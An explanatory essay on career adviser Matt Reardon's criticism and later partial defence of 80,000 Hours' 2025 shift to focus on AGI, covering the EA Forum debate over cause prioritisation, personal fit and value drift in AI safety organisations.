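# Matt Reardon on effective altruism and 80,000 Hours' focus on AGI

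## Matt Reardon and the 2025 decision of 80,000 Hours to focus on AGI

Matt Reardon is a former career adviser who writes about effective altruism (EA) and its community. EA is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. Reardon spent three years at 80,000 Hours, EA's best-known careers organisation, a nonprofit that helps people find careers in which they can do a lot of good. In March 2025 its staff announced that they would put all their proactive effort into helping the world get safely through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Reardon has called the change a loss for EA, but says 80,000 Hours has a strong argument that the world gained enough to offset it.

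Reardon has a law degree from Harvard and worked as a patent litigator at Sidley Austin in Chicago before moving into career advice. In his essay *12 theses on EA*, he writes that he has been involved in the community since 2015, ran EA groups at Harvard and gave $45,000 to EA causes. At 80,000 Hours, he was responsible for the growth and quality of the one-on-one advising service, according to *Matt Reardon*, a staff profile from his next employer, LawAI.

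Reardon posts as Mjreard on the EA Forum, the effective altruism community's main discussion site. He once explained there that a full-time adviser holds only about 400 calls a year because each person takes about 2.25 hours of preparation, conversation and follow-up, and advisers also have to keep up with the job markets they cover. He also wrote that the service's top priority was already existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential, but that callers did not have to be open to working on it or to consider themselves effective altruists.

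Reardon had left 80,000 Hours before the announcement. In early October 2024, on an informal podcast he hosted for the organisation, he said he was going to run programmes at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank that works on the legal problems AI raises. In an introduction he added before the episode came out, he said he no longer worked at 80,000 Hours. He writes in *12 theses on EA* that he spent ten months at a "safety-oriented AI org", presumably LawAI. Georgia Tech's *AI and the Law With Matt Reardon* (2025), a notice for a talk on 12 November 2025, lists him as a former program manager at LawAI, so he must have started there by about January 2025.

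Reardon said on the podcast that he left 80,000 Hours because he wanted a bigger challenge and disagreed with his manager about vision, a disagreement for which he mostly blamed himself. He did not resign over the AGI announcement, and he left for a job in AI governance, so his criticism probably does not come from thinking AI is a minor problem. He has since founded the Network for EA Support & Training (NEST), which trains the organisers of in-person EA groups, and he writes the Substack newsletter *From Matter*.

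### Cause-impartial and multi-cause

Effective altruists use the term "cause prioritisation" for comparing problems such as AI risk, factory farming and global disease to decide where more work does the most good. In the October 2024 episode, Reardon described the community as starting with every option open and then narrowing as quickly as it can to what is really important. Arden Koehler, who leads the web programme at 80,000 Hours, answered that EA also tries to be pluralist and to respect people's own views about what they should work on.

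An organisation is cause-impartial, or cause-neutral, if it chooses causes only by how much good it expects the work to do. It is multi-cause if it serves people across several causes, whatever it ranks first. An organisation that compares every problem without favouritism, concludes that AI comes first by a wide margin and then works only on AI is still cause-impartial, but it is no longer multi-cause. One commenter defended 80,000 Hours by pointing out that it had never covered opera or beach clean-ups either, because its staff had always picked the causes they thought most important. Most of the people whom the decision upset were sad to lose a multi-cause service, so showing that 80,000 Hours was still impartial did little to console them.

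### What the staff decided, and why

*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Niel Bowerman, 2025) announced the decision on the EA Forum on 20 March 2025. The decision kept AI risk at the top of the organisation's list of problems, where it had been since 2016, but changed how much other work the staff would do. Bowerman is the organisation's chief executive.

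Bowerman gave three reasons. The first was that AGI by 2030 was plausible, which was much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. The second was that people could still influence how AGI turned out, because laws and norms had not yet settled. The third was that 80,000 Hours was in a position to help more people do so before it was too late. These reasons depend on one another, because if AGI is decades away, people can probably influence it for longer, and an organisation has time to build up its AI work without dropping anything. Bowerman argued that AGI by 2030 was plausible enough to act on, not that it was certain, and he called the strategy a bet that might fail.

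The staff decided to judge new work by how much it helps make AI go better, which Bowerman distinguished from how AI-related it is. Advice on preventing pandemics in a world of powerful AI, for example, meets this standard. Bowerman told readers to expect no new articles for the foreseeable future on topics with no bearing on AGI, since these would not meet it. The staff would also do little or no research into careers in other causes, and would do less to build the EA community.

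The change affected some parts of the organisation more than others. Advisers had already been giving priority to people interested in AI risk. The job board would keep listing other roles, but Conor Barnes, who runs it, said that the bar would rise mostly for global health, animal welfare and climate, where his team would put less effort into finding vacancies. The podcast changed most. In 2024 about 12 of the 38 episodes on the main feed dealt with AI, and the podcast team at 80,000 Hours said that this did not match the urgency they felt. They tentatively planned to raise the share from just under a third to about 80% over the next two years.

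80,000 Hours kept its existing articles and episodes online, though staff might promote the non-AI ones less. It also kept the career guide and went ahead with publishing it as a book, partly to help readers learn to think about the impact of their careers. 80,000 Hours and Bowerman said that not everyone trying to maximise the good they do should work on AI, and named Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers as organisations already giving career advice in the areas 80,000 Hours was leaving.

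### Uncertainty about the top cause

Some critics shared the staff's best guess that AI was the most pressing problem. One of them, the Forum user zdgroff, worked on AI full-time but was still disappointed by the decision, and argued that central EA organisations should not commit entirely to one cause while so much remains uncertain.

Part of that uncertainty is moral. Zdgroff argued that ranking existential risk above animal welfare or global health requires longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now. It may also require what philosophers call fanaticism, a readiness to let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes settle a decision. The rest of the uncertainty is empirical. Forecast dates for AGI had moved closer, but the case for AGI being an existential risk had not obviously become stronger. Zdgroff also cited the community's own survey,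 in which existential risk was not the top cause of most effective altruists, and about 30% said they would not have got involved if EA had not focused on the cause they cared about most.

Koehler replied that the risks from AGI are high enough to prioritise without any fanaticism, though doing so may require some concern for future beings. She accepted that the audience might shrink, but thought that careers differ so much in impact that telling people plainly how urgent AI looks could do more good even with fewer readers. She also hoped that the new message would reach others, such as older people. Zdgroff found her argument reasonable and disagreed only mildly, but still held that an organisation that began as a general one should not overwhelmingly prioritise AGI as long as fanaticism is a serious worry.

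Koehler had a better answer to that than the one about fanaticism. She wrote that 80,000 Hours had long put more weight on existential risk than the community as a whole, while the community went on supporting other work. Her best guess was that this arrangement was good. On this view, the community can hedge without each organisation doing so. That seems right, but only if somebody else serves the people 80,000 Hours stops serving.

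Two other objections concerned the phrase "making AGI go well". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller saw no credible path to safe AGI in the time available and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign for shutting development down. The staff replied that they were much less pessimistic, and that the new focus would include working out how a long pause might be possible. Another commenter feared a future in which humans keep control but go on eating meat and spread animal suffering on an enormous scale. Cody Fenwick, also on the staff, replied that the staff had chosen the phrase partly because it covers both extinction and a future locked into harmful values. He granted that too little work might be going into the latter danger.

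### A lost entry point

The user Rockwell found the new direction valuable, even exciting, but wished a sister organisation had taken it on. Rockwell argued that newer projects could not quickly replace a multi-cause advice service with thirteen years of refinement, a strong position in search results and the community's trust. Rockwell also argued that, even on the AI worldview, if powerful AI is five years away, the world needs its specialists in nuclear and biological risk at their best now, whether or not they believe the forecast. Fenwick agreed with much of this and said that such work was in scope where it was relevant to a world with rapidly advancing AI. But he saw less of a break than Rockwell did, because the career guide would stay and 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for years.

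The decision immediately created a problem for student groups. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, said that his group ended its introductory course by encouraging participants to sign up for a call with 80,000 Hours. The organisers were already uneasy about presenting the service as good for all kinds of EA careers when they knew how far it leaned towards AI. After the decision, he said, they would probably stop recommending the calls. Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours suggested that groups offer students a choice of advisers and recommend 80,000 Hours' material with clearer caveats.

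Nick Laing, who works outside AI, thought that sending a student to 80,000 Hours would now feel like a bait and switch. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda disagreed, arguing that if the advisers hold strong opinions about where their advice leads, it is far better to say so than to only appear open-minded. A commenter named Jason pointed out that advice can range from counselling built around the client to outright recruiting, and that a therapist who keeps personal opinions out of the room is not being dishonest. An adviser who has decided how hard to steer clients owes them candour, but that doesn't settle how hard to steer, which is what 80,000 Hours had changed.

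Håkon Harnes asked why the staff had not created a separate brand for AI careers. Koehler said that they were considering a second website, though not a second organisation, but that she leaned weakly against it because it would take a lot of work and time and the shift was urgent. She added that the existing site claimed to give people the key information for a high-impact career while underplaying the chance that AGI was near. Harnes also worried about newcomers, who often arrive through global health or animal welfare and come to AI later. Chana Messinger, a new member of staff, conceded that the effect on newcomers was "definitely a hit", but she thought it was worth taking.

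The best evidence for Harnes's worry comes from Romain, a co-founder of the French giving initiative Mieux Donner, who found EA while looking up how to do good with his career. He was quite sure that he would have skipped a site about AI or existential risk. Because the site was broader, he kept reading and came to see existential risk as a top priority, and the largest share of his previous year's donations went to AI. He urged 80,000 Hours to shift its resources without changing its branding. The staff said that they planned to keep their branding "cause-neutral (& cause-opinionated)" while making the focus on AGI much clearer on the site. One case cannot show how common this route is, but it does show how a narrower brand could lose AI safety some supporters.

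Another commenter argued that EA should have at least one organisation that gives career advice across causes, and that this organisation should be 80,000 Hours. Someone replied that EA urgently needs a first-rate organisation for careers in AI risk, and that 80,000 Hours should become one because it may be the only organisation able to do so fast enough. Both could be right about what EA needs, in which case the dispute is over which gap another organisation could fill sooner. This was a difficulty for the critics, because Probably Good already offered general advice, and one reader who had been reluctant to recommend its website now thought it much better. But Laing called the alternatives minnows. The Centre for Effective Altruism said that it would keep building the community around general principles and would help fill some of the gap.

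### The complaint about tone

Laing objected mainly to how Bowerman had written the post. He found it upbeat and tone-deaf, with almost no recognition that it would hurt people who had committed themselves to EA and worked on global health or animals. He said its section on what the change meant for other causes left out the most likely consequences, which were that some members would no longer feel served by a leading EA organisation and that fewer people would find their way into EA at all. He was sure the staff had discussed these things, but the post made it look as if they had not.

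Bowerman apologised. He wrote that he had come into EA through global health himself and did not want anyone in that field or in animal welfare to feel bad about their work. Koehler said she had reviewed the draft mainly for clarity and brevity, and wished she had done more to show the thought behind the trade-offs. Manuel Allgaier, however, thought the post was clear and sober.

Bowerman did not change his position on the substance. He told Laing that the purpose of 80,000 Hours was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to get people into EA. Laing answered that it plays an enormous role in getting people into EA, whatever its purpose. Both statements are true, which is why apologies could improve the tone without resolving the disagreement. Staff who are responsible for their impact on the world may be right to treat the community as one means among several, but people who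 relied on 80,000 Hours as an entry point to EA still lose it.

### The forecast since then

The evidence for the 2030 date included the aggregate forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, analysis of how far AI developers can keep scaling up, and the opinions of insiders at AI companies. David Mathers objected strongly to the Metaculus forecast because an AI system could meet its criteria through tasks such as passing a few benchmarks and assembling a complicated model car, with no test of work that lasts days or weeks. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. According to Fenwick, the Metaculus estimate was around 2056 to 2058 in March 2022 and 2030 three years later.

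The staff's definition of AGI, which Bowerman had cut from the post for brevity, came from researchers at Google DeepMind. It requires a system to perform as well as at least half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This is less demanding than replacing any knowledge worker in any job, which is what Mathers took AGI to mean, so "AGI by 2030" was a more modest prediction than many readers probably assumed.

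Mathers had also doubted that AI models could stay coherent over long tasks. That doubt looks weaker now, because by late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The staff of 80,000 Hours have nevertheless pushed back their AGI forecasts. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the version of the announcement on the organization's own website, referred to AGI by 2030 until January 2026 and now refers to AGI within the next decade. The staff still think AGI by 2030 is plausible, but they think it is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035, and they give neither period a probability of more than half.

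By then the new strategy was well under way. In July 2025 the organisation had released *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), a video essay on AI 2027, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few intense years. The later dates do not undo the case for such work, since Bowerman's argument required only that AGI be plausible and soon. But they do weaken one reply to the critics. Koehler had argued against a separate website partly because the shift was urgent and a new site would need time to find an audience. On the revised forecast, it would probably have had more time.

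## Should 80,000 Hours teach how to choose a cause, or the cause it chose?

Reardon's own criticism of the new focus does not depend on when AGI arrives. It concerns what 80,000 Hours teaches. In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, an essay he wrote in 2025 while the new focus was still fresh, he described a wave of prominent effective altruists and EA organisations coming to identify only with AI safety, and called 80,000 Hours perhaps the clearest example. His passage on it is a few sentences long, but together with a comment he made later it amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

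1. Working out which causes and projects do the most good is the core of EA.
2. 80,000 Hours was always fundamentally about doing this in a thorough and practical way.
3. With the new focus, its staff are in effect saying that "the analysis is done": doing the most good means steering AI, and only the particulars remain.
4. So the community is losing its leading teacher of the skill that defines it.

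Most effective altruists would accept the first premise in some form. Abi Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, describes EA as a habit of asking how many people something helps, whether anyone else is working on it, whether it would happen anyway and whether it works when tested. In a Forum comment on whether EA was dying, Koehler granted that shorter AI timelines leave less room for debate and that people could reasonably be sad about that. But she said EA had always been about doing what seems good for the world, "not just talking / thinking hard about what's good". On her view, how much time people should spend comparing causes depends on what else they could do with it.

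Reardon's second premise overstates what the old 80,000 Hours offered, and so what the shift took away. Some time before the shift, Arden Koehler explained how the staff ranked problems. They surveyed colleagues and outside advisers but had no formula for combining the answers. She made the final call and said readers should expect her own views to have an outsized influence. The staff had also stopped publishing numerical scores, because the scores had not been driving their views and suggested a precision they did not have. They had only two researchers at the time. In the same discussion, a university teacher was already wary of recommending the site to students who did not share its longtermism. Readers could learn a lot from the reasons the staff gave, but they mostly got the staff's considered verdict.

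Reardon anticipated the defence that organisations that now put AI up front are perhaps only being more honest, since programmes that build the EA community had always, to some degree, measured their success by how many people moved into AI careers. He replied that this begs the question, because it assumes that the aim was to get people into AI. If the aim was for them to do the most good, all things considered, it mattered how they reached their decisions. Some would rightly decide on something else, and one might find a mistake in the moral case for AI safety that everyone else had missed.

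This is a good reply to an organiser who only ever wanted recruits for AI. It is less effective against 80,000 Hours, whose staff can say that they compared the causes first and are now open about the result. They would still have to explain why they should mainly teach the result rather than the method.

### A student who is better suited to animal advocacy

Reardon cared about the method partly because of personal fit, meaning how well a particular person would do in a particular line of work. He wrote that someone's fit and drive for helping animals might make that the better choice overall. Koehler had made a similar point years earlier in *Problem areas beyond 80,000 Hours' current priorities*, which she posted under her Forum name, Ardenlk. She called an issue "the most pressing" if a person who could succeed equally at anything would do the most good by working on it. Few people could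 succeed equally at anything, so the most pressing issue may not be the best one for a particular person to work on.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a student would get ten units of useful work done in animal advocacy but only one in AI safety. If a unit of animal advocacy is worth 1, AI safety is her better choice only if a unit of that work is worth more than 10.

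| Value of one unit of AI work | Value of her AI career | Value of her animal advocacy career | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10 | Animal advocacy |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | AI |

She should choose AI only if it is more than 10 times as valuable as animal advocacy, because she is 10 times as good at animal advocacy. A student who is only twice as good at animal advocacy should choose AI if it is more than twice as valuable. Neither student can decide from a list with AI at the top, because a list doesn't show how much more valuable one cause is than another. *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours* (80,000 Hours, 2026) puts the gravest dangers from advanced AI ahead of other problems "by a considerable margin". That helps, but the first student needs to know whether AI is closer to 3 or 30 times as valuable, and to judge that she has to follow the comparison herself.

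Suppose she thinks 3 and 30 are equally likely. If she has to decide now, she should go into AI, which is worth 16.5 on average against 10 for animal advocacy. If she could find out the true figure first, she would choose animal advocacy in one case and AI in the other, for an average of 20. Finding out would therefore add up to 3.5 units, about a fifth of what she gets by following the list. In practice the gain would be smaller, since research rarely settles such questions and takes time she could spend working. There would be no gain if even the lowest plausible figure were above 10. So Reardon's argument is strongest for people who are much better at some kinds of work than others and for comparisons that are still very uncertain, and weakest if the staff are right that AI leads by a huge margin.

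The staff accept the point about fit. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours and Bowerman told readers wondering whether to do the same to consider their own situation and fit. But a student who follows that advice and chooses animal advocacy will now find little new research from 80,000 Hours to help her.

### Koehler's reply

Koehler answered the essay on the EA Forum. She shared several of Reardon's worries and wanted to see more research comparing causes, but she thought he had mischaracterised 80,000 Hours. She argued that every person and organisation has to aim at some nearer outcome as a proxy for the good. 80,000 Hours used to aim at career changes that were not necessarily in any one cause, and now it aims at helping people make AGI go well. In her view, the proxy had changed, but the staff were still trying to do the most good and looking for the best means.

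She also said that EA ideas remained an important part of the strategy. People need them in any field, but most of all in jobs where they could do a lot of accidental harm, such as those at AI companies. She realised that this might sound like lip service, so she described two things happening inside the organisation.

The first was her own team's strategy for the website. The team wrote in an internal document that using the site should ideally change at least three things about people: their awareness of how far AI could transform the world, their career position, and what she nicknamed their "EA mindset". She meant using ideas such as impartiality, scope sensitivity (giving a problem more weight the more individuals it affects) and thinking on the margin (asking what one more person's work would add). Trying to do all this would make the site more complex and drive some readers away. Koehler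 thought it was worth it, because otherwise people might jump into any job with "AI safety" in its name without asking whether it helps.

Her other example was Bowerman, who had recently spent several weeks mainly comparing problems within AI. He was trying to work out whether additional talented people could do the most good working on the risk of coups carried out with AI, the rights and welfare of digital minds, or AI systems that pursue catastrophic goals of their own. The staff argued about how much these problems differ in importance, and about whether people have to get the treatment of digital minds right before AI becomes extremely powerful, in case bad early policies become permanent. She concluded from this that the analysis was not finished.

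Koehler is right that everyone needs a proxy, but the old one left users some room to correct the staff's ranking of causes, whereas the staff now assume that the ranking is right. When they aimed at career changes in any cause, they could count the student who went into animal advocacy as a success, even if they would have preferred her to work on AI. Now her choice counts for little, however good her reasons.

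Her example about Bowerman also supports Reardon's point more than she acknowledged. Reardon had written that 80,000 Hours would now look only at the particulars of what to do in AI, and the questions on her list are of that kind. Answering them is hard and takes the same skills as comparing causes, but someone could answer all of them without ever learning that factory farming deserved the effort more.

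80,000 Hours describes itself as cause-neutral and says it would change its work if AI were no longer the most pressing problem. 80,000 Hours and Bowerman set a "reasonably high threshold" for such a change and planned to watch for signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about where AI is heading or how much good the strategy was doing. Neither would show that another cause had become more important. The staff do little or no research into careers in other causes, so they would probably have to rely on other people to notice.

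80,000 Hours' publications since then offer some support for each side. In September 2026, the menu on its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* page still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems. A few months earlier, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, its co-founder Benjamin Todd explained how to look for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, and why this method led him and his colleagues from global health to pandemics and AI. He adapted the article from a chapter of his new book, so some new readers are still learning the method.

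However, in June 2025 the staff removed what they call "meta" problems from their main list, including building effective altruism and global priorities research, the study of how causes compare. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) gives simplicity and clarity as the reason. Koehler also dropped an update to the profile on building EA so she could work on AGI. The third premise therefore looks about half right. The staff have, for now, finished comparing causes to choose their own work, but they still show readers how they did it.

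### Who is left to put process first?

Reardon accepted that Koehler faced a real dilemma. For him the central question was whether an organisation foregrounds "process (EA) or conclusion (AGI go well)". It can start with how to work out what does the most good and let AI come up as one answer, or it can start with the conclusion about AI and use EA's ideas to explain and refine it. He thought the whole field was rushing towards the conclusion, and that it was especially bad for 80,000 Hours, "the paragon of process discourse", to join in. "Who's left", he asked, to foreground process? He knew that Koehler was trying to do both, but doubted that even she could succeed.

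Koehler had already run into this difficulty. When she described the website's redesign, she asked how her team could introduce people to the urgency of AI, teach them EA ideas and help them change careers, and which of these should come first. One of them has to, and visitors who leave early will see only that one.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports local groups and runs the EA Forum and the main EA conferences, has explicitly taken on the job that Reardon feared nobody would do. In 2025 it described its approach as "principles-first", meaning that it is committed to general principles over any one cause. It also reported that 25% more people engaged with its programmes that year.

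CEA may not be doing this job well. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) supports the principles-first idea but thinks CEA is too concerned with growth. hbesceli thinks CEA should be asking whether EA "embodies and nurtures EA principles", and sees serious reasons to worry that it doesn't, because the community has become more ideological and less truth-seeking. If so, more people could join a principles-first community without getting better at comparing causes. CEA is also putting less work into the Forum, where people do much of this comparing in public. In *moving on from the ea forum*, a departing member of CEA's online team estimated that the equivalent of just over one and a half full-time staff were working on the site in 2026, and said this might fall further.

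CEA mostly serves people who have already found EA or are close to it, whereas 80,000 Hours says its audience is much wider than the EA community. The AI safety field is unlikely to teach newcomers to compare causes either. Olvera says the field has built its own ways of recruiting people, many of whom come because they care about AI and not because of EA, and that it is in practice becoming a separate movement.

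Koehler gave a fuller answer in September 2025, in a memo she had written for a meeting of people who coordinate EA community building. She argued that her team, and perhaps other AI-focused organisations, should keep teaching EA's ideas and encouraging people to get involved in the community. She was speaking for herself and not for 80,000 Hours as a whole, though she said the view was helping to shape her team's strategy.

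Koehler argued that work on AGI needs people who keep thinking and correcting their course, because nobody yet knows which projects will help. She compared the effort to a startup still testing its widgets, rather than a factory that only needs more staff and money. If AI progress speeds up, people will have to make more of their decisions in unfamiliar conditions and with little guidance from institutions. AI will also raise moral questions too new for common sense to have settled, such as what rights AI systems should have. Hype, money and politics will pull people away from doing what is right, and a community that talks openly about morality can help them resist. She thought EA was at least somewhat good at producing flexible, morally serious people, partly because it presents itself as a question.

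She then looked for a better candidate but found none. The rationalists, a community devoted to improving human reasoning, are flexible and care about AGI, but they focus more on thinking accurately than on doing good. The professional AI safety field prefers concrete action to frequent rethinking, and its wish to seem normal conflicts with explicit moral argument. The School of Moral Ambition, a newer movement, did not seem to be working on AI. Starting something new would be slow and probably fail.

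One commenter on her draft thought that this is a very short period in which people do not need EA to see why AI safety matters. On this view, effective altruists earlier had to be unusual enough to see it before everyone else did, and they will soon face enormous questions about what kind of future to create. Another commenter doubted that teaching the concepts achieves much in itself, and thought they work only on people already inclined towards EA. If so, 80,000 Hours does more by finding such people and introducing them to one another than by teaching them, and Reardon's worry about lost teaching should be a worry about lost introductions. When the shift was new, Koehler also expected some loss there, guessing that 80,000 Hours would contribute at least slightly less to EA's growth. It had no plans to cut its links to the community, though, and would keep telling newsletter readers about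 EA conferences.

The memo makes a strong case for teaching process, but as a way to make AGI go well. Reardon also wanted people to learn process so they could question whether to work on AGI at all. Koehler agreed in a footnote that it is valuable to have a community that might move on from AI if something more pressing came up, but she left that outside the memo's scope.

CEA teaches the community how to choose a cause, and 80,000 Hours still does so in its career guide and in Todd's book. If Reardon meant that nobody would teach this skill, he overstated the loss. But he was right that no organisation with comparable reach among newcomers now puts it first. In March 2026, he started a project to address this by reviving in-person EA groups.

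### Reardon's later defence of the shift

Later, probably in October or early November 2026, Reardon took the other side. Someone on the EA Forum had called eight of 80,000 Hours' problem profiles bizarre and seems to have accused the staff of seeking out strange causes. Reardon pointed out that the site groups five of them as "emerging priorities", which he took as a sign that the staff know they sound strange. He added that effective altruists look for neglected problems, which tend to sound odd because few people have heard of them.

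In what appears to be the same discussion, he agreed that EA had lost something but said that 80,000 Hours "has a strong argument that *the world* has gained enough" to offset it. He said he had talked to the staff about this and that they had made the choice consciously. They think the people they attract and direct to AI safety and the more niche areas will do more good than the people they put off would have done. He added that "EA is not self recommending", meaning that following EA's principles does not always require promoting EA or continuing its most characteristic activity. Sometimes the most EA thing to do is to stop dwelling on which cause is best and act, even with more uncertainty or more public appeal than would be ideal.

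This mostly fits with what he had written before. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* opens by conceding that many of the people who rebranded themselves around AI safety were not making a mistake, and that insisting on pure means can do the world too much harm. Near the end, Reardon admits to being "a bad EA" because he cares more about the idea of EA than about impact. He can therefore consistently mourn a loss to EA and still think that the world came out ahead. He had also made a similar comment before, posting as Mjreard, when he told another critic of the community's direction that the most charitable explanation was that people disagreed about what does the most good.

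He also stopped short of endorsing the shift, though he said the staff have a strong argument. Nobody has published the figures that would test their forecast about which users will do more good.

But his emphasis changed. In 2025 he treated the end of cause comparison at 80,000 Hours as a danger to doing good, because the staff might be wrong about AI or about what suits a particular person. In 2026 he called it a reasonable bet and a loss mainly to EA. As he now describes it, the staff weighed the users they attract against the users they put off. That leaves out the people he had worried about most, those who arrive, accept that AI comes first and never learn how to check whether it does.

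## How AI safety work can lose sight of doing good

Apart from a short passage on 80,000 Hours, *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* is mostly about people who already work on AI safety and their organisations. Reardon worries that these organisations are playing down what they care about to gain influence, and that some will have stopped caring about it by the time they are influential.

Reardon puts this in terms of terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which they want only as a means to something else. For an effective altruist in AI safety, the terminal goal is a good long-run future, and reducing existential risk is the most obvious way to get one. Talented staff, political connections and a respectable reputation are instrumental. He thinks people easily confuse the two kinds of goal. For example, someone might decide that a particular house or job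 will make them happy, then spend years pursuing it and forget about being happy.

### From a broader message to a different aim

The problem starts with recruitment. "AI safety" can mean preventing human extinction, but it can also mean making AI less racist or stopping petty scams. This vagueness helps with recruiting, because talk of extinction or morality puts some talented people off. Reardon says the more successful organisations avoid even saying that their goal is to stop AI from killing everyone. They hope that new people, or enough of them, will work out what matters once they are in the job.

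Those recruits then become colleagues. Reardon asks what the mix of collaborators will be in five years, and whether they will support unpopular actions if reducing existential risk requires them. Growth alone can change the mix a lot. Suppose 18 of an organisation's 20 staff joined to reduce existential risk. The organisation doubles in size every year, and half of each year's new hires share that aim. After three years, 88 of its 160 staff share the aim. The proportion has fallen from 90% to 55% without anybody changing their mind, and it would fall faster if the most committed people disliked the change and left.

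Organisations also shift to safer, lower-stakes questions to win conventional credibility, planning to turn to existential risk when there is something useful to do about it. Reardon agrees that this is working and that there are few good policy opportunities to reduce existential risk at the moment. But he thinks people who make arguments to gain influence will become less critical of other things that bring influence, including weak projects and unsuitable hires.

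The habit then spreads through status. Newcomers admire people who run think tanks and meet officials. These people no longer compare causes in public, worry about their own donations or debate population ethics, the study of how to value lives that might or might not come to exist. Organisers of local groups copy them and skip the background ethics, so their members learn how to gain influence but not what it was meant to achieve.

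Reardon compares all this to a political career. A young idealist makes one compromise after another and eventually votes to add $5 trillion to the national debt so as not to let the party down before close midterm elections. The politician is retiring next term and no longer needs the votes, but still compromises out of habit.

The comparison is imperfect, because politicians depend on voters who may not share their ideals, whereas many AI safety groups depend on funders who do. Ozzie, a commenter on the EA Forum, argued that funding was still much of the problem, because EA had only a few large funders and they were more interested in specific AI safety topics than in exploratory work on ethics or reasoning. Reardon replied that perhaps 200 people in the world could lead the kind of project that Open Philanthropy, then the name of EA's largest funder, would enthusiastically support. He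 thought these people could safely be 20 to 30% more explicit about the risks they cared about.

Ozzie doubted it. He argued that nonprofit leaders fear having to lay off staff, and that over time people either come to believe what suits their funding or get frustrated and leave. Reardon largely agreed and admitted he had been too categorical about how safe their funding was. But he did not think Open Philanthropy was asking anyone to care less about existential risk. He thought that funders and grantees both had the right terminal goal, and that each side had picked up the idea that speaking plainly about it was embarrassing and counterproductive. If he is right, the habit should be fairly easy to break, since either side could start speaking plainly. Ozzie also pointed out that groups unsure of continued EA funding look for money elsewhere, often at the expense of work on existential risk.

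### The retreat and the BlueDot course

Reardon first cites a retreat run by a former EA group that had taken a neutral name. Only 3 or 4 of the about 25 people there were vegetarian or vegan, while he would have expected 17 or 18 (about 70%). Someone gave a short talk on earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Reardon expected hard questions about which charities do the most good. Instead, most people nodded politely, a few asked things like whether this wasn't the government's job, and a few were mildly offended.

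He labels the story "fictionalized", so it illustrates his worry and its numbers are not data. Even a real headcount would be hard to interpret, because diet is a poor measure of whether someone is trying to do the most good. One reader who agreed with much of the essay objected that going vegan is among the least cost-effective ways to help. Forum moderator Will Aldred suggested another explanation in *Will Aldred's Quick takes* (2022), a series of short Forum posts. He proposed that a vegan diet has almost no downside for some people but does serious harm to the health, productivity and social life of others, most of whom try it and give up. The cool response to the talk on giving would be better evidence, if it happened as described.

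Reardon's other example is BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety. He complains that the most digestible summary of AI risks in its curriculum listed discrimination, copyright infringement, worker exploitation, invasions of privacy, reduced social connection and malfunctioning autonomous vehicles before what he calls "real risks". He would have minded less if participants had then compared how serious these were. But he writes that he spoke several times to someone who had finished the course and seemed not to know that existential risk was a concern at all. He says he chose BlueDot because its materials are public, and that he has seen worse elsewhere.

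These conversations are the best evidence in the essay, because Reardon had them himself and they bear directly on recruitment. If people can finish an AI safety course without hearing or remembering that AI might cause human extinction, they probably won't all "catch on" later. But he doesn't say how many of the graduates he met did understand this, and the order of topics in one reading is weak evidence about a whole course. The conversations also don't show what happens after such people are hired. To find out, someone would have to ask people entering AI safety what they want to achieve, and ask them again a few years later. Reardon cites no such survey.

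*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, an earlier online dialogue, gives some independent support to Reardon's claim that people in the field play down their real concerns. One participant wondered whether to open meetings by admitting to a deep fear of human extinction within a decade, and thought that "we're systematically misleading people about how worried we are". This supports Reardon's claim that the message has changed, but if anything counts slightly against his claim that the aim has changed, because someone troubled by hiding a goal clearly still has it.

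### Three ways to lose the aim

A commenter on the Forum separated three things that could go wrong, and warned that the descriptions were caricatures.

In "never turning back the wheel", people keep caring about existential risk but never get round to reducing it. There is always more influence to gain, and nobody can be sure that superintelligent AI is only a couple of years away, so they keep waiting until the period when their influence would have mattered most has passed.

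The phrase "classic murder-Gandhi" refers to a story by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Gandhi is offered money to take a pill that makes him very slightly more willing to kill. Once he has taken one, he objects a little less to the next. Similarly, someone who spends years among policy staff may come to believe sincerely that unemployment matters as much as extinction. An organisation can change in the same way if it hires for outside expertise and its most committed staff leave.

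The commenter called the last one "social status misgeneralization". Among effective altruists, people earn respect by being principled and working on existential risk, so wanting respect leads them to do useful work. Once they are in the wider world, where people earn respect by building better products or taking up popular issues, the same desire leads them to do those things instead.

The commenter guessed that status was the most common problem. Reardon answered that all three were probably happening and making one another worse, but he was less sure of the proportions. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An organisation that is likely to wait too long can decide in advance what would make it stop building influence and start using it. But if its values change, the people meant to carry out that plan will no longer want to. For changing values and the pull of status,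 it makes more sense to follow Reardon's advice to keep in touch with people who still talk about the original aim.

Being among effective altruists only partly protects people, because status can mislead them there too. On the Forum, Aldred described moving from research on nuclear risk to AI governance, partly because it had become socially difficult to work on nuclear risk as an effective altruist. In many conversations, Aldred ended up defending not working on AI. Aldred worried that pressure like this would shut out other important causes. So people who go back to EA to check their aims may hear again that AI comes first.

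### How much drift would be too much?

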